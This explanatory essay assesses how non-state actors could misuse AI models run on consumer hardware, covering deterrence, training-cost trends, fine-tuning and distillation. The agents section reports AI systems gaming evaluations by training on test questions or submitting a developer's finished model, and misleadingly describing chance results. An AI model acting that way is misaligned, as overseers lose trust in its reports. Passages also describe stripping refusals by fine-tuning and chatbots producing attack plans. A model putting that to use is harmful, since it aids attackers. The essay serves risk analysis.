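# Preventing Misuse of Dangerous AI by Non-State Actors When It Runs on Consumer Hardware

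## What is the problem, and who might misuse these systems?

A non-state actor is a person or group that does not act for a government. In debates about AI, the term covers criminals, terrorist groups and lone attackers. The fear is that they will use AI systems to break into computer networks, make biological or chemical weapons, or defraud large numbers of people. At present, the most capable systems, known as frontier models, run in data centres controlled by a few companies, which can refuse a request or close an account. Their control over any single ability is probably temporary, because as methods improve, the same level of performance takes less computing. An ability that needs a large data centre this year may need a rented server next year and a gaming computer later on.

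*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) calls this the access effect, in which the biggest spender reaches a given ability first and actors with smaller budgets reach it later. It also describes a performance effect, in which the same improvements let the biggest spender do more with its money. The leading companies should therefore have something stronger by the time a dangerous ability arrives on a home computer. That stronger system might help with defence, or its abilities might spread to home computers in turn.

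Researchers disagree about how bad this could get. Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, observe that AI developers and the British and American government institutes that assess AI risks now treat a major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical terror attack as a credible concern. Subrahmanian (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, expects AI to make propaganda, recruitment and planning easier without transforming terrorism overnight, and to improve the tools for counter-terrorism as well. These views conflict less than they seem to, because Subrahmanian describes the typical case while Casper and colleagues describe the worst one. Most of the argument about consumer hardware (computers and graphics cards that a private person can buy in a shop) concerns the worst case.

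### Training a model and running it

When people discuss "AI at home", they often conflate training a model, downloading one that somebody else trained, and running one, which differ enormously in cost.

A modern AI model is a neural network, a web of simple calculating units joined by connections whose strengths are set by numbers called weights. Training finds those numbers. The developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the output is wrong. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the first stage of training, which needs the most computation, occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Engineers use "compute" to mean either the calculation or the hardware that supplies it, and they count training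 compute in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations. Training produces a file of weights, and anyone who has that file has the model.

Inference is running the finished model to answer a user's question. Each reply takes a tiny fraction of the compute used in training, so a person who could never train a model may still be able to run one. However, recent gains in ability have come increasingly from letting models calculate for longer before they answer, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A hobbyist with a copy of the model may therefore get slower or weaker results from it than a data centre would.

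Fine-tuning lies between the two. It trains an existing model further on a narrower set of examples, at a small fraction of the original cost. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on radiological images. The same technique can undo a model's training to refuse dangerous requests.

### What outsiders can see

Developers release models in two main ways. A closed model stays on the developer's servers, and customers send requests to it over the internet. Anybody can download the weights of an open-weight model, then run and modify it. Intermediate arrangements exist, but *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) puts the important boundary at the point where the weights become public. After that, the developer can no longer update its filters, watch for suspicious patterns of use, revoke access or shut the system down, and it cannot recall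 the copies.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google monitor use of their closed models and publish periodic reports on abuse. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) summarises these reports and finds that attackers mostly use the models to gather information, write and debug malicious software and compose phishing messages. This speeds up their existing work but rarely produces a novel attack. Nobody could write such a report about models on private computers, because no company sees the requests, although the police may find traces if they later seize the machine. A rented server is an intermediate case, because the hosting firm has a customer account and a payment record but ordinarily does not inspect what its customers run.

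Known cases of misuse come disproportionately from closed services because their operators keep records. A low count of known cases involving models run at home is therefore weak evidence that such misuse is rare.

Even when a provider can see a request, it may fail to stop it. On 18 November 2026 the US Government Accountability Office reported that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all produced viable plans for terrorist attacks when its investigators prompted them (recounted in Juelich 2026, *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*). The safeguards on a closed model (trained refusals, filters, account bans) can fail, but the provider still has a log and can try to fix the flaw for all users at once.

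### Routes to a dangerous ability

Nearly all groups that might want an AI system for a harmful purpose cannot afford to train a leading one at today's prices. A better gaming computer changes very little, since training needs thousands of data-centre chips working together. Falling costs will make training more feasible for these groups over a longer period, more so for systems with narrow or older abilities than for frontier systems.

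Adapting a model that somebody else has paid to train is far cheaper than training one from scratch. The models available to adapt are capable, since open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by less than a year in late 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report*'s Second Key Update (2025). A related technique, distillation, trains a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one, which can be closed. Not every user needs the skill to adapt a model, because one competent person can do it and sell the result to others. Brookings' *The implications of the AI boom for nonstate armed actors* (2024) describes WormGPT and FraudGPT, criminal chatbots sold on the dark web, at least one of which may derive from GPT-J, an early open model.

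Stealing weights is harder. Zhang describes a scale from the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, that sorts would-be thieves of weights into five tiers, from amateurs to the top-priority operations of the most capable states. A thief in the second tier is one person proficient in information security, with a few weeks and up to $10,000. Google DeepMind's safety policy, which Zhang quotes, says the low- and medium-resourced actors who would gain most from help with weapons are unlikely to be able to steal the model themselves. But they could use a model that someone else stole. *AI Integrity* (2026) lists stealing weights among profitable crimes, and once stolen weights circulate, people can use them just like openly released weights. A stolen frontier model would probably be too big for a home computer at first, so whoever obtained it would have to rent hardware.

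The last route is to misuse a closed service, which requires only a phone. McElroy (2026) reported in *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* a finding by the organisation Tech Against Terrorism that an Al Qaeda-aligned cell had researched bomb-making with ChatGPT before the deadly explosion in New Delhi in November 2025.

Cheap and powerful consumer hardware lets people run downloaded or leaked model weights, and do some modest fine-tuning, unobserved. It hardly helps anyone train a frontier model, and people never needed it to misuse a chatbot on a company's server.

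### Who the actors are

Companies' descriptions of the people who might misuse their models are vague. Zhang reviewed the safety policies of twelve frontier developers and found that a few describe a specific kind of person. The start-up Magic imagined a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of compute. Others use labels like "low-skilled" without defining them, and some describe nobody. Major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have largely published nothing of the kind, although they have the least control over their models after release.

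Zhang instead rates an actor on six attributes: technical skill with AI, prior knowledge of the harmful field, organisation, equipment, money and time. The skill scale corresponds to the routes above. A "basic" actor can only prompt a model through an existing interface. An "intermediate" one can run a model on their own machine, which includes quantisation (storing weights with fewer bits so that they fit into less memory). Changing the weights directly takes an "expert", two levels above that, unless somebody else has already done it and shared the result.

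Lone attackers usually have little money and no organisation. Their motives are the most varied, and their plans are the hardest to detect because they have no accomplices to talk to. In August 2026 Canadian police arrested a teenager in Montreal on suspicion of planning a school attack and alleged that he had used AI in the planning. *"Tell me how to make a bomb"* (Renard, Cook and Vlagyimirova, 2026), an analysis for the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), counts at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 that involved generative AI.

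Criminals want money, which gives them a reason to invest in AI but also to keep their victims alive and solvent. The danger from them therefore lies mainly in volume, as people who previously lacked the skill carry out more intrusions, fraud and extortion. *AI Integrity* describes this as a shift towards "quantity over quality", in which many moderately skilled attackers together pose a serious risk even if each campaign is cruder than a state's. Criminals can also cause more damage than they intend, as when the 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline crippled the largest fuel pipeline in the United States.

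Organised terrorist groups have members, funds, time and sometimes territory. The best evidence on how one of them uses AI comes from Antonia Juelich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy, who conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram in north-east Nigeria. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* (2026) reports that she found both main factions using AI for weapons support, tactical planning, operational security and reviews after missions. The Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes one ex-militant she interviewed on why AI appealed to them: "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy." The interviews are good evidence that such groups can and do use AI, but they rely on former members' recollections and don't establish how many more people died as a result.

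Real actors combine features of these types. Zhang gives the example of a small cell of home-grown extremists with almost no money or equipment but plenty of specialist knowledge and patience. Monitoring for large budgets would miss such a group.

### Why deterrence works poorly here

Deterrence discourages an act by threatening to punish whoever does it. It depends on identifying the culprit and on the culprit caring about the punishment. States meet both conditions fairly well, since they have territory, leaders and armies that an enemy can strike. Many criminals do too, because they want money and could do little with it in prison, although a gang operating from a country unwilling to extradite has much less to fear.

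Terrorist organisations may be easier to deter than some of their members. According to *AI Integrity*, these organisations want to hold territory and survive, which gives them something to lose, and foreign groups risk retaliation that could end their operations. A member on a suicide mission has no such stake. The same is true of people in what Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, calls the "apocalyptic residual", who would act in ways that destroy civilisation even at great personal loss. *Who would destroy the world?* (2016), from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, gives possible examples, including apocalyptic believers who think the world must end to be saved, and extreme negative utilitarians, who hold that morality consists in minimising suffering and might conclude that a world without people would contain no suffering. Such people are very rare, and threats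 are almost useless against them.

Models run at home weaken the other condition, identification. Planning an attack through a closed chatbot leaves a record with a company that may know the user's name, but planning it with a downloaded model does not. Investigators therefore have less evidence, and the attacker has more reason to expect to get away with it.

### The many-hands argument

If ten million people can cause mass harm, even a tiny malicious share is a problem, whereas if only a handful of companies can, it is enough to watch them. Bostrom gives the best-known version of this argument. He imagines a world where physics allows anyone to set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. He argues that some cities would then be destroyed, almost by the law of large numbers, because any randomly chosen person has some small chance of wanting to set one off, out of hatred,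 revenge, delusion or curiosity.

The arithmetic is short. Let *N* be the number of people with access to the dangerous ability, *m* the share of them who would try to use it for mass harm, and *s* the chance that an attempt succeeds. The expected number of successful attacks is

$$E = N \times m \times s.$$

Suppose, using invented but not absurd numbers, that ten million people have a computer that can run the model and one in a million of them would try to misuse it for an attack. If every attempt succeeds (*s* = 1), the expected number of attacks is ten, and the probability of at least one is above 99.99 per cent. If only a thousand people had access and the same share of them would try, the expected number would be 0.001. The expected number is ten thousand times higher in the first case because ten thousand times as many people have access.

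The example's result depends almost entirely on setting *s* to 1, which assumes that anyone with access also has the ability to succeed. If only one attempt in a thousand succeeds, the expected number of successful attacks drops from ten to 0.01, or about a one per cent chance of any successful attack. It therefore helps to consider attempts and success separately, as *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) does when it examines whether AI-assisted planning raises the rate of attempts or the rate of success.

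History suggests that *s* has been low for the worst weapons. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese doomsday cult, had plenty of money and wanted to kill on a large scale, but its biological weapons failed. *AI and Cheap Weapons*, an essay on how such systems might spread, describes several of the cult's blunders, including growing a vaccine strain of anthrax that could not kill as intended. The essay treats the failure as a warning, because the cult lacked understanding, which a capable model could supply. In a 2026 trial that Zhang describes, novices with AI models did about four times better on biosecurity knowledge tasks than novices with an internet search. Knowledge tasks are some way from a working weapon, however, and a model on a home computer cannot supply restricted materials or laboratory skill. Access to a model comes much closer to giving someone the ability to hack, because most of that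 work is done on a computer.

How low *s* must be depends on how much damage one success would do. Bostrom compares two weapons that would each take five semi-skilled people a year to make. If the weapon is one bulky, low-yield nuclear device, civilisation would probably cope. If it is a pathogen that can kill billions from a single release, he expects disaster within a few years, because one group is enough to cause it.

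Multiplying the three numbers also treats them as independent, and they probably aren't. The true figure is lower than the formula gives if the people most bent on mass murder tend to be less competent or less patient than average, and higher if a few of them are trained biologists. The value of *m* can also change, and Bostrom expects the idea to occur to far more people after the first attack.

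## How fast does the cost of training a given ability fall?

How many people can access a dangerous ability depends partly on the cost of training a model that has it. That cost falls because chip makers sell more computation per dollar each year and because researchers learn to get the same result with less computation. The second trend is usually called "algorithmic progress", although much of it may come from better training data.

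### Cheaper chips and better methods

These two gains multiply. If a dollar buys twice as much calculation as before and the model needs only a third as much, training costs a sixth of what it did. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* writes the relationship as

$$p = f_a(f_h(i)),$$

where *i* is the money a developer spends, $f_h$ converts money into operations, $f_a$ converts operations into performance, and *p* is the performance of the finished model. Both functions improve over time.

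The paper's main example is ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs used to test image recognition. In 2017 it cost more than $1,000 to train a program that labelled 93 per cent of the photographs correctly. By 2021 it cost $5. The paper's separate rates of improvement for chips and training methods roughly account for the drop. The number of calculations graphics chips could do per dollar doubled about every two years, a factor of four over the period, while better methods halved the compute needed every nine months, a factor of about 40. Together, these would make training about 160 times cheaper, compared with an actual fall of about 200 times.

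Costs have fallen more slowly for language models. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, cost about $43,000 in computing to train. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy later reported training a slightly better model for about $73 (quoted in Willison, 2026), so the cost fell about 2.5-fold each year. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach breaks down the savings in Karpathy's 2024 replication, which cost $672. Hardware had become about ten times cheaper per operation, and the replication used about a third as many operations. The remaining factor of just over two probably came from making fuller use of the chips.

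Suppose training becomes ten times more efficient. An ability that cost $100 million to train now costs $10 million, which many more companies can afford (the access effect). A company that still spends $100 million gets a model that would previously have cost $1 billion (the performance effect).

The biggest developers have also been raising their spending. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, while methods have improved roughly two- to sixfold a year. Together, these gains give the leaders the equivalent of a ten- to thirtyfold increase in compute each year, whereas a group with fixed hardware gains only from the better methods. *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less*, from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, argues that efficiency gains will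 likely push this spending up further.

This kind of lead matters less where performance has a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with more than 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better program would be of little use and followers can catch up.

### Estimates of algorithmic progress

Algorithmic progress is much harder to measure than the price of chips, and estimates of it range from under two to about sixty times a year. An estimate of six means that after one year the same ability needs a sixth of the training compute.

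The best-known estimate is that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level of performance falls about threefold each year. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues derived it in 2024 from hundreds of language models built between 2012 and 2023. It covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, so it excludes gains from later stages, such as training a model to reason through a problem before it answers.

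Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the figure at about six. Any single benchmark (a standard test) soon becomes too easy to separate good models from better ones, so they combined 38 benchmarks into one ability score for each of 179 models. They then assumed that

$$C_m = k \log F_m + b,$$

where $C_m$ is a model's ability score, $F_m$ is its training compute, *k* measures how much ability extra compute buys, and *b* measures the quality of the methods and data. To find *k*, they compared models of different sizes that a developer had built to the same recipe. Its average value was 0.168. Among the leading models, *b* rose by about 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed score fell by a factor of $e^{0.297/0.168}$, or about six.

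The weak point is *k*, which is estimated from twelve models across three generations of Meta's Llama. The Llama 2 models alone imply a fourfold yearly gain, and the Llama 3.1 models alone imply a twentyfold gain. The full uncertainty range is from no gain to a fiftyfold gain.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses a simpler method. It picks a score on an index of popular benchmarks, finds each model from 2023 to 2025 that reached the score with less training compute than any before it, and fits a line through them to estimate how fast the required compute fell. Across different scores, the median was a 16-fold fall per year, and a weighted average was almost 60-fold. As a check, the post compares two models from the Chinese company Alibaba, released about seven months apart. The newer one performed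 better with roughly a tenth of the training compute.

The method is noisy, and one score level implied a gain of about 30,000 times a year. Critics attributed the high estimates to models such as Llama 3.1 and xAI's Grok 3, which many people think used far more compute than they needed. That would make later models that matched them look very efficient. Removing those two lowered the weighted average from 57 to 44 and left the median at 16, so they explain only a small part of the result. The post's overall best guess is 20, with an 80 per cent range from 2 to 200.

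Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a review of the literature, estimates that training methods become about ten times more efficient each year, with a range from 2 to 50, and calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". It also raises a good objection to the high figures. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. At ten times a year, the newer model's methods would be about a million times more efficient, yet the two designs look fairly similar.

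Experiments suggest lower figures. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with and without important inventions from 2012 to 2023, and found that the inventions together reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 10. Adding published estimates for inventions the researchers hadn't tested brought the total to less than a factor of 100. The 2024 study had found a 22,000-fold gain over the same years.

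Most of the gap may come from replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the transformer, which underlies today's language models. The transformer's advantage grows with the size of the training run, from about 6-fold at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP to 26-fold at 3×10<sup>16</sup> in these experiments. Extending the trend to the large runs of 2023 gives a total gain of 3,360-fold, or about 2.1 times a year. The extension covers several orders of magnitude, so I would not put much weight on the exact number, but it suggests that big developers have gained far more from new methods than small developers have.

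Gundlach's later analysis of a contest to train a GPT-2-sized model as fast as possible is consistent with this. He finds a gain of about 1.6 times a year with the training data held constant, and about 2.2 times with a rough allowance for better data.

### Why the estimates differ

Some of the disagreement is about whether to measure frontier progress or catch-up progress. Frontier progress is how much further the leading developer could go with the same compute. Catch-up progress is how cheaply others can reach an ability that already exists. Catching up is easier because followers know the goal is reachable, can copy published methods, and can train on a stronger model's outputs. For example, DeepSeek-V3 became the best open pre-trained model of its time with a tenth of the compute used for Llama 3, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*.

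Distillation can make progress look very fast. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's abilities with 3 per cent of the compute, not counting the compute used to train the teacher. Ho and colleagues tried to exclude distilled models, while MIRI's post includes them. Including them makes sense for a question about misuse, as long as a stronger model exists and the follower has access to its outputs.

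Benchmark scores can also make the cost of training a given ability seem to fall faster than it does. Developers optimise new models for the tests that are currently popular, which raises their scores relative to those of older models. Many recent models also do more computation before they answer, which shifts some of the cost from training to each use.

How fast the cost falls therefore depends on who is catching up. A tenfold to twentyfold drop each year is plausible for a well-funded company that can copy from stronger models. For someone training a model from scratch on a small machine, the experiments suggest that the yearly drop is closer to twofold.

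### How long until one graphics card is enough?

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, argues that governments could probably no longer control AI by controlling compute if a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model. A short formula gives a rough idea of when that might happen. Let *C* be the compute that a model needs today, *B* the compute available to the person who wants to train it, and *g* the yearly gain from better methods. After *t* years the model needs only $C/g^t$. Setting that equal to *B* gives

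$$t = \frac{\ln(C/B)}{\ln g}.$$

Assume a card that can do 2×10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s, about a tenth of the peak speed that Gundlach gives for Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip. This is a round assumption for a top gaming card. Real training runs never reach peak speed, so assume the card manages 40 per cent of it. A year has about 3.15×10<sup>7</sup> seconds, so

$$B = 2\times10^{14} \times 0.4 \times 3.15\times10^{7} \approx 2.5\times10^{21}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

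Training takes about six operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word). In a year, this card could therefore train a model with four billion weights, which is small by current standards, on 100 billion tokens.

The target is a model that needed 2×10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train, which is 8,000 times what the card can supply in a year. This is between the figures that Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives for DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model (4×10<sup>24</sup>), and o1, the OpenAI model it rivalled (a speculative 4×10<sup>25</sup>). The table shows the wait at different rates of progress, first with today's card and then with a card that doubles in speed every two years at the same price.

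| Yearly gain from methods (*g*) | Years, same card | Years, improving cards |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 19 | 11 |
| 2.1 | 12 | 8 |
| 3 | 8 | 6 |
| 6 | 5 | 4 |
| 10 | 4 | 3 |
| 60 | 2 | 2 |

These are the dates when training could start, and the run would take another year. The wait depends far more on *g* than on the target model's training compute. At *g* = 6, targeting DeepSeek-R1 shortens the wait from five years to about four, and targeting a model that took 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP lengthens it to about six. A group with a hundred cards that could work together perfectly would wait about two and a half years.

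The two-year figure is hard to believe. An 8,000-fold saving is comparable to the total saving researchers achieved between 2012 and 2023. The 2024 study estimated that total at 22,000-fold, and Gundlach and colleagues estimated it at 3,360-fold. Much of that gain appeared only in large training runs, but the formula assumes it would carry over to a run 8,000 times smaller. The high values of *g* come from companies copying one another, all of which had data centres, and nobody has shown that these values apply to a single card.

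The formula also treats *g* as constant, but *g* could fall as researchers use up the easier improvements, or rise if AI systems take over more of the research. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates that each further 1 per cent improvement in a GPT-2 training contest costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour, and has begun testing how well AI agents can do the same work.

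The table also leaves out several practical requirements that make training at home harder. A card needs enough memory to hold the model and the extra numbers that training generates. The developer needs good data, the skill to use it, and compute for failed attempts. At large AI companies, experiments take more compute than the final training runs.

### An expert AI scientist for a few million dollars

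A sequel to *AI and Cheap Weapons*, posted on the forum LessWrong, uses similar reasoning to project the cost of training a far more capable AI, one that could give expert advice in any science, including the biology of dangerous pathogens. By its estimate, a leading company could afford to train such an AI by the early 2030s, and the price would fall to a few million dollars by the end of that decade.

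In 2023, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu estimated how much compute a language model would need before its scientific papers became indistinguishable from an expert's. Their method considers a judge who reads a paper until sure whether a person or a machine wrote it. The better the model, the more text the judge needs, just as a coin that lands heads 90 per cent of the time can be exposed in a handful of flips, while one that lands heads 51 per cent of the time takes more than 16,000. Past training runs show how a model's errors in predicting text shrink as compute grows. Extending that curve until the judge would need more text than a whole paper contains gives about 10<sup>35</sup> FLOP, a billion times the 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP that the largest runs have only recently passed. Barnett and Besiroglu treat this as an upper bound, because better methods should need less compute.

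A price of a few million dollars doesn't follow from the upper bound of 10<sup>35</sup> FLOP. At the H100 rental price that Gundlach gives for 2024, a dollar buys about 2×10<sup>18</sup> FLOP at peak speed, so 10<sup>35</sup> FLOP would cost about $50 quadrillion, hundreds of times the world's yearly output. The projection also assumes that progress will stop after a gain of about 250-fold in hardware and 10,000-fold in methods. Together, these gains would cut the price by at most a factor of 2.5 million, to about $20 billion. Buying the chips rather than renting them would lower it further, but not by a factor of thousands. For the price to reach a few million dollars within these limits, the true requirement would have to be around 3×10<sup>31</sup> FLOP or less, several thousand times below the upper bound.

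It may well be that low. The estimate assumes a model that only learns to predict text, and Gundlach and colleagues cite work suggesting that the move to reasoning models alone brought gains equivalent to about ten times as much pre-training compute. Human scientists also learn from far less text than any language model is trained on. Someone who wants help with a single pathogen doesn't need an expert in every science, so a model that gives dangerous advice could become cheap to train well before the full AI scientist does.

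Other assumptions may make the projection overestimate what such a model could do. A paper can look like an expert wrote it even if its experiments are wrong or never happened. By the usual rule of about twenty tokens per weight, a run of 10<sup>35</sup> FLOP would also need around 6×10<sup>17</sup> tokens of training text, far more than the internet contains. The general argument that today's most expensive ability gets cheaper every year still holds despite these problems, but the projected dates are poorly supported.

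### Does the leaders' advantage protect anyone?

The first companies to build AI with a dangerous ability can test for it and warn governments while few others have it. This gives defenders a period that Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, calls an adaptation buffer. The companies can also use their stronger models for defence, for example to find and fix software flaws before weaker models can exploit them.

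This lead is likely to last. In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI concluded that developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably couldn't make up the difference through efficiency. Richer companies invent at least as much as poorer ones, and each can copy the other. Distillation favours followers, but Epoch AI expects it to narrow a tenfold gap without closing it.

How much a lead in AI capability protects people depends on the kind of harm. When attackers and defenders search the same program for flaws, the side with the better model has an advantage. But a pathogen made with the help of a weaker model is no less deadly because a better model exists. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* acknowledges that biotechnology may greatly favour attackers. Even in software, a fix protects only the people who install it, so a hospital running an old version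 remains open to an attack that the leading companies learned to stop years earlier.

Meanwhile, the older ability keeps getting cheaper to reproduce, partly because the leaders' success shows others what is possible. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, was a major advance, but a small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months, despite having little public information about it. If a leader publishes a model's weights, others can use the model immediately without paying to train it, so the cost of training no longer protects against misuse.

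## Could a small group train or adapt a dangerous model itself?

A small group can already adapt a model that someone else trained, sometimes for less than the price of a laptop. Training a comparable general model from scratch still takes millions of dollars, a skilled team and months of work. A specialist model, such as one trained on DNA or protein sequences, can cost far less to train than a frontier system, but it does only one kind of task.

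### What the computing costs

The prices in this table are rough. They use the 2024 rental price for Nvidia's H100 chips from the previous section and assume the chips run at 40 per cent of their peak speed, so a dollar buys about 8×10<sup>17</sup> FLOP.

| Undertaking | Example | Compute (FLOP) | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier general model | xAI's Grok 4 | about 5×10<sup>26</sup> | $600 million |
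| Cheaper general model | DeepSeek-R1 | 4×10<sup>24</sup> | $5 million |
| Large DNA model | Evo 2, 40 billion weights | 2×10<sup>24</sup> | $3 million |
| Smaller DNA model | Evo 2, 7 billion weights | 10<sup>23</sup> | $130,000 |
| Distilling reasoning into an existing model | 32 billion weights, 4 billion tokens | 8×10<sup>20</sup> | $1,000 |
| Short fine-tuning run | Ten hours on one H100 | 3×10<sup>19</sup> | $40 |

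The figures for Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 are Epoch AI's estimates. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, released Evo 2 in 2025. It trained the larger version on 9.3 trillion DNA letters and the smaller on 2.4 trillion, and the table counts six operations per weight for each letter.

Biological sequence models learn patterns in DNA or proteins much as language models learn patterns in text. They can propose new sequences or predict how a change would affect an existing one. Some take a lot of computation to train. EvolutionaryScale reported using about 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP for the largest version of its protein model ESM3, a quarter of the estimate for DeepSeek-R1. An attacker would have little reason to train such a model from scratch. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) assumes that people who want to design dangerous viruses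 would download a published model and fine-tune it on public biological data. They would still need a biologist to judge the results and a laboratory to make anything from them.

### What a group needs besides chips

Failed experiments add to the cost. According to Epoch AI, even MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese companies that can copy methods from richer rivals, spend much more compute on experiments than on final runs. A newcomer trying to build something like DeepSeek-R1 would therefore probably pay several times the $5 million in the table.

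Junior researchers at DeepSeek earn roughly $100,000 to $200,000 a year, so hiring ten of them would add one or two million dollars a year. A criminal gang might raise that money, but it would also have to find ten people with these skills who were willing to work for it and keep quiet.

Ordinary training text is easy to get because several research groups have published large, cleaned collections. Teaching a model to reason is harder because it usually takes many problems with answers that a computer can check, and software that lets the model practise on them by trial and error. Good data on weapons or advanced hacking is scarcer still, and the group needs someone who knows the field well enough to tell which data is good.

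A group also has to avoid attention for as long as the work lasts. Training a model like DeepSeek-R1 in a hundred days would take about 580 H100s. Legitimate start-ups rent clusters of that size, so the order would not be suspicious in itself, but it would leave a contract and a payment trail. A frontier run is much harder to hide because it needs an enormous data centre. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) notes that governments' plans for overseeing AI rely on these data centres being easy to find. Fine-tuning a small model on one chip for an afternoon would attract no notice.

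### How much AI agents help

AI coding agents, which write and run programs with little supervision, now do some of this work. In *PostTrainBench* (2026), an agent receives a small "base" model, which has learned to predict text but not yet to follow instructions, and has ten hours on one H100 to improve the model's score on a given test. The base models average 7.5 per cent across the tests without further training, while the versions their developers trained to follow instructions average 51.1 per cent. By November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 32.9 per cent, closing almost 60 per cent of that gap, according to *TrainExplorer* (2026).

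Agents do even better on narrow targets. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained a small Google model to score 89 per cent on a test of using software tools, beating Google's own version. An attacker who wants one ability and doesn't care what happens to the rest has a similarly narrow target. The attacker also doesn't need an agent from a company that keeps logs, because *TrainExplorer* ran its system on GLM-5.2, an open-weight model.

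The base models in these tests have at most four billion weights, however, and training a model a hundred times larger across many chips brings engineering problems that the tests do not cover. Some agents also cheated, by training on the test questions or by downloading the developer's finished model and submitting that. (For an attacker, downloading the finished model would often be the sensible choice.)

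Agents are much weaker at finding new methods. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, gave two leading models 3,000 hours of chip time each and asked them to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, after adjusting for its slower training, and Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both repeated near-identical runs until chance produced a better score, then described the results misleadingly. Newer models that probably knew the published method did better but still fell short of it, so part of the difficulty was carrying out a known idea.

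METR found a similar pattern in a wider set of tasks, with models improving quickly where a computer could check the answer (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

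Agents therefore probably remove most of the need for programming skill in fine-tuning a small model towards a target that is easy to score. They save time and can run experiments overnight, but somebody still has to pay for failed experiments and notice when a reported success is false. False successes are hard for novices to spot, especially in fields like biology, where the true test of an answer happens in a laboratory.

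### Distillation

A latecomer can avoid much of the leader's cost by using the leader's model to train its own. The latecomer sends the strong "teacher" model a large number of questions, collects the answers, ideally with the reasoning written out, and trains a weaker "student" model to produce similar ones. Because the student learns from worked solutions, the latecomer doesn't have to repeat much of the experimentation and trial and error that produced the teacher's good reasoning.

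Epoch AI estimates that distilling DeepSeek-R1 takes around four billion tokens of data, compared with trillions for an ordinary training run. It also estimates that distillation reduces the compute needed several-fold across a broad range of abilities, and by far more for some narrow ones.

Distilled models retain some abilities better than others. DeepSeek-R1 scored 97.3 per cent on a set of competition mathematics problems, and a model with seven billion weights distilled from it scored 92.8. On graduate-level science questions, the smaller model scored 49.1 per cent, against 71.5 for R1. Small distilled models tend to be worst at tasks that depend on recalling many facts, which may limit their use for weapons more than for writing malicious code.

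*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, published by the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI in September 2026, named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (formerly Zhipu AI). The agencies alleged that these firms had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, and that distillation was the core of their strategy. The firms allegedly shared premium subscriptions among teams and used grey-market intermediaries to get around regional bans. The agencies also called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data.

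Even the advisory describes distillation as a legitimate and useful research technique. The dispute is mostly about breaking the American companies' terms of use and evading their controls. Distillation is unlikely to explain all of the firms' progress, because a model usually needs large-scale trial and error of its own to reason well across many kinds of task, as Epoch AI points out.

The advisory lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Those two models came out after mid-2025, and R1 first appeared in January 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. The list is therefore weak evidence about how DeepSeek built the original R1.

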